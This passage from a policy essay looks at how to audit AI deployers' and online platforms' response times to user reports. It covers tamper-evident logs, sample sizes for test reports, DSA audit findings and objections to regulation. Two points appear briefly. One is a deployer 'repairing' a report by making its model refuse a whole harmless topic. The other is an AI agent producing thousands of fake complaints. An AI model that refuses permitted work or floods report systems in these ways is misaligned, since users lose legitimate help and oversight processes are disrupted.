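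None of these items would show that a deployer closed a report by making its model refuse a whole topic. To catch that, someone has to ask the model the same harmless questions before and after the repair and publish how many it refuses each time.

### Checking the company's records

An auditor who relies on the company's log of reports needs to know that nobody has rewritten it. A hash function helps with this. It turns any text into a short code, and changing even one character of the text gives a different code. The company can calculate a code for each new entry from the entry itself and the code before it:

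*F*(*k*) = hash(*F*(*k* − 1), entry *k*).

If someone later changes entry 500, the codes for that entry and every later one no longer match. The company deposits its latest code with the auditor each day, so it can't recalculate those codes unnoticed. An ambulance service that had kept such a log could not have changed hundreds of response times months later without the auditor being able to detect it.

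The chain doesn't prove that an entry was true when staff made it, or that they logged every report. If each person who sends a report got a signed receipt with the time and code of their entry, they could later show that the company had dropped it. The log needs only codes and times, so the company can still delete personal details when the law requires it.

The auditor should also take a sample of closed reports from the log, find each report's original message and the changes that closed it, and recalculate the delay. This catches wrong times but can't find reports that never entered the log. For those, the auditor has to start from inboxes, support tickets and app messages and look for each report in the log. A random sample may include few of the slowest cases, so the auditor should check all of those separately.

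The auditor can also detect missing reports by comparing totals. If a deployer starts the quarter with 2,000 open reports, receives 45,000 and closes 44,000, it should end with 3,000. If the log shows only 1,800, then 1,200 reports are missing. The auditor can also count the open reports on a few unannounced days and use Little's law to check the average delay against those counts.

Senders such as charities and trusted flaggers often also record when they sent each notice, and an auditor can compare those times with the company's. Senders who keep careful records may be unusually dissatisfied, but that hardly affects the comparison, because both times are for the same report. If the company regularly records a start time six days after the sender's, it is starting the clock late.

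*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, by Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), proposes recalculating the totals in a social platform's transparency report from the company's statements in the DSA database and flagging any differences. Trujillo and colleagues later did this for eight platforms.

The other check compares the database with the platform's internal data, which regulators and approved researchers can request under Article 40 of the DSA. Software would sort the moderated posts by type of violation and reconstruct the statement the platform should have submitted for each one. Tessa and colleagues designed this check to find missing or mislabelled decisions. It could also test response times if the internal data included the time each notice arrived.

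### How many test reports are enough

Suppose a deployer says it answers nearly all serious reports within 72 hours, and outsiders send test reports to find out. If a share *p* of all answers is late and the tests are independent, the chance that all *n* answers arrive on time is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is roughly 3/*n*. If the true late share were any higher, the testers would see a perfect result less than one time in twenty.

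| Test reports | Late answers | Upper limit on the late share (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |

Sixty tests are enough to rule out a share of late answers above about 5%, but they can easily miss a smaller problem. If 2% of answers are late, there is a 30% chance that all 60 arrive on time.

Testers can also check a specific claim. Suppose a company says it answers 90% of reports on time, but 12 of 60 test reports get late answers. If the claim were true, a result at least that poor would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

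The 60 tests have to cover different problems, or they will have the same weakness as the test on X, where 25 removals amounted to about five results. Separate results for each language or type of harm also require separate samples. Testing two classes in four languages would take 480 reports, with 60 for each combination.

HateAid (2025), a German organisation that helps people who face online abuse, tested platforms by reporting posts to them. It found the posts through manual searches and in cases its counselling service had handled. Qualified lawyers reviewed each post, and HateAid reported only those that were very likely illegal. It documented every report but cautioned that the results weren't representative. Testers of a chatbot would need to record the prompt, the answer, the model version and the time, so that the company couldn't dismiss the fault as impossible to reproduce.

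Nobody should send false reports of threats to life, so auditors would have to check that class from the company's records.

### What DSA auditors already check

Under Article 37 of the DSA, very large platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how the audits work. Auditors reach a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" conclusion on each legal duty, and they must be highly, though not absolutely, confident in it. They can see internal data, interview staff and run tests on the live service. They must choose their samples without interference from the company and explain the sample size.

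Where the law requires a company to publish information, auditors must check it for material errors or omissions that could make it misleading. This check already covers the median response times in platforms' transparency reports. However, auditors base their test for each duty on benchmarks the company supplies. If a platform's benchmark for a "timely" decision is seven days, the auditor can criticise that benchmark and still find that the platform complied. An outside specification would give every auditor the same benchmark.

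KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 21 platforms and two search engines. Negative conclusions about the handling of notices became less common, but negative conclusions about telling people the outcome became much more common:

| DSA duty | Negative, 2023/24 | Negative, 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding on notices in a timely and careful way, Article 16(6) | 36% | 14% |
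| Telling the sender the decision and how to contest it, Article 16(5) | 15% | 43% |
| Telling people the outcome of a complaint, Article 20(5) | 15% | 24% |
| Giving trusted flaggers priority, Article 22(1) | 0% | 23% |
| Publishing moderation figures, Article 15(1) | 31% | 22% |

The 43% is nine of the 21 platforms. Auditors reached no conclusion about another four, so more than half of the 17 platforms they judged failed. Four services were new to the audits that year, which makes the change from the previous year less certain. A platform can evidently decide on a notice in time and still leave the sender waiting to hear about it, which is a good reason to measure response time until the sender knows the outcome.

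KPMG sells these audits and benefits if companies think compliance is difficult, so its count needs checking against the original reports. BDO, the audit firm X hired, gave no negative conclusion on any single duty but a negative opinion overall, which matches KPMG's entry for X (*X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, 2025). That supports only one entry, and the 43% also depends on the reports about the other platforms.

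BDO left ten duties untested, including both of the Article 16 duties in the table, because the European Commission was investigating X over them. For another 14 duties, X reported that no relevant case had occurred, so BDO checked only how the process was designed. Someone in Jane Doe's position therefore can't learn from BDO's audit whether X handled notices on time.

Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, explains that an industry group whose members include BDO, KPMG, EY and Deloitte advises auditors to withhold conclusions in such cases. The Commission may have evidence that the auditors haven't seen. FTI Consulting, X's previous auditor, had ignored this advice and criticised X's handling of risks. X declined to follow its recommendations and then hired BDO. The law allows a company to change auditors, but being able to replace a critical one weakens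 the check.

Reporting a measured response time could avoid part of this problem. An auditor can confirm that the 99th percentile response time was 40 days without deciding whether 40 days broke the law, and an open investigation is no reason to omit the measurement. A regulator could also choose the auditor and charge the company for the work.

The overall opinions provide very little information because one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. In 2024/25, 19 of the 23 services got a negative opinion. Google (2025) complained about this rule after its auditor found that it had met 94% of its duties, and pointed out that a single isolated event can lead to a negative conclusion. Its criticism is reasonable, and a published set of delays would be more informative than an overall opinion.

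Audits also miss problems in the figures themselves, or describe them vaguely. Albert reports that researchers found it hard to tell what methods and evidence the auditors had used. According to KPMG, auditors did find some transparency reports that didn't match the company's internal data, and some calculations that nobody had documented or verified. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) says companies had not published all of this year's documents by 1 December. It adds that the audits and risk reports don't establish whether companies are keeping users safe. X's new risk report, for example, treats fake intimate images mostly as something people make elsewhere.

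ChatGPT's search function will also need a yearly audit, as Vermeulen and Lemoine note. The first audited period starts four months after OpenAI received notice of the designation, around the end of 2026, and the auditor then has up to a year to complete the report. OpenAI may take another three months to publish it, so the public might not see it until early 2028. The audit may also leave out the median times for notices about ChatGPT, which OpenAI publishes voluntarily.

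AI standards offer less guidance. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, calls for organisations to give outsiders a way to report harm and to plan how they will tell users about incidents. It doesn't set a response time or define how to measure one, so a company could be certified under it and still take months to answer a report.

### Objections and replies

Researchers have called for incident reporting mainly to help governments anticipate risks. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report incidents and near misses to governments, independent experts and one another. The records would include how the company responded to each incident, so adding dates would be a small change. But the scheme wouldn't by itself get an answer for the person who complained.

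Free-expression groups worry that any pressure for speed leads companies to delete lawful material. The specification sets no deadline and counts a refusal with reasons as a proper answer. It also counts successful appeals from people whose posts the company removed. This is only a partial safeguard because many people never appeal, so an auditor would need to read a sample of removals, including some that nobody contested.

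Also, senders often can't tell whether something is illegal. Trujillo and colleagues cite research showing that the DSA's process asks people without legal training to classify what they report. Under the specification, a sender would only have to describe the harm, and the deployer would sort the reports.

Companies object to the cost of audits and to revealing confidential information. The cost of checking decisions looks modest for a large deployer. If a typical report takes 26 minutes to review, as in the earlier example of a ten-person team, rereading 300 of them takes 130 hours, or a little over three weeks for one person. Checking repairs to a model would take longer and need engineers.

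Some secrecy is justified, because announcing that a particular security flaw had been open for 60 days would help attackers. A company can instead publish delays for a whole class of reports and describe the flaws after repairing them. Kolt and colleagues would give commercially sensitive details only to governments, and would share information about risks only with developers that contribute their own. In a dispute over access to a DSA risk document, the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, recommended that the Commission assess the document individually and release as much as possible. The same approach would suit audit reports, since a trade secret elsewhere in a report doesn't justify withholding the response times.

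Small deployers have a stronger case for lighter rules. A clinic that receives 12 reports a year doesn't need percentiles or an auditor. It could publish the date of receipt and the outcome of each report. It also can't repair a model it rents from another company, so it should record when it passes a report to the model's provider, and the provider should record when it receives the report. Otherwise, each could blame the other for the delay.

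Machine-written reports threaten deployers of every size. One person with an AI agent can produce thousands of plausible complaints, each worded differently. If a team can close 550 reports a day and already receives 500 real ones, 100 fake ones daily would add 50 a day to the backlog, or 4,500 in three months. The platforms' existing defences don't look strong. KPMG found that negative conclusions about the duty to suspend people who send unfounded notices rose from 15% to 25%, partly because some platforms couldn't track repeat offenders.

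A deployer could group reports by problem, limit how many one account can send, and publish the number it filters out as spam. It shouldn't reject a report just because software wrote it, since a victim may use a chatbot to describe what happened in a second language. The auditor should read a sample of the filtered reports. If 300 chosen at random include no genuine complaint, then genuine complaints probably make up less than 1% of the reports filtered out.

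### Publishing, auditing or setting a limit

| Approach | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publication only | Cheap, and could start within months | Outsiders can't tell whether the figures are true |
| Audited publication | Someone with access to the records checks them | The results arrive late, and the company usually pays the auditor |
| Binding target | The strongest pressure to act | The strongest temptation to rush or to alter the records |

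Publication alone can change behaviour, as the experiment with hospital ratings in Wisconsin suggested. It works less well when every company calculates its figure differently, so a common specification would help even without an audit. The European Commission discussed the DSA database and transparency reports with platforms and national regulators on 2 December 2026, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Adding the date of each notice, which the database lacks, would be a useful next step.

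An audit is most useful for the items that outsiders can't observe, such as open reports, changed labels and late starts. A full audit isn't needed every year. A regulator could require monthly figures, send test reports throughout the year, and order a full audit if the test results don't match the reported figures. That would also shorten the long wait for audit results under the DSA.

A binding target needs a harm with a clear start and end, and a time limit that suits nearly every case. Intimate images meet those conditions fairly well, so the 48-hour limit in the United States is a reasonable choice. No single limit suits repairs to a model, because a safe repair may take an hour or a month. A regulator could instead limit the time for the first step to contain the harm and leave the time for the full repair open. It would also do well to collect audited figures for a year before choosing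 the number of hours, since without them it may set a target that every company already meets or that none can.
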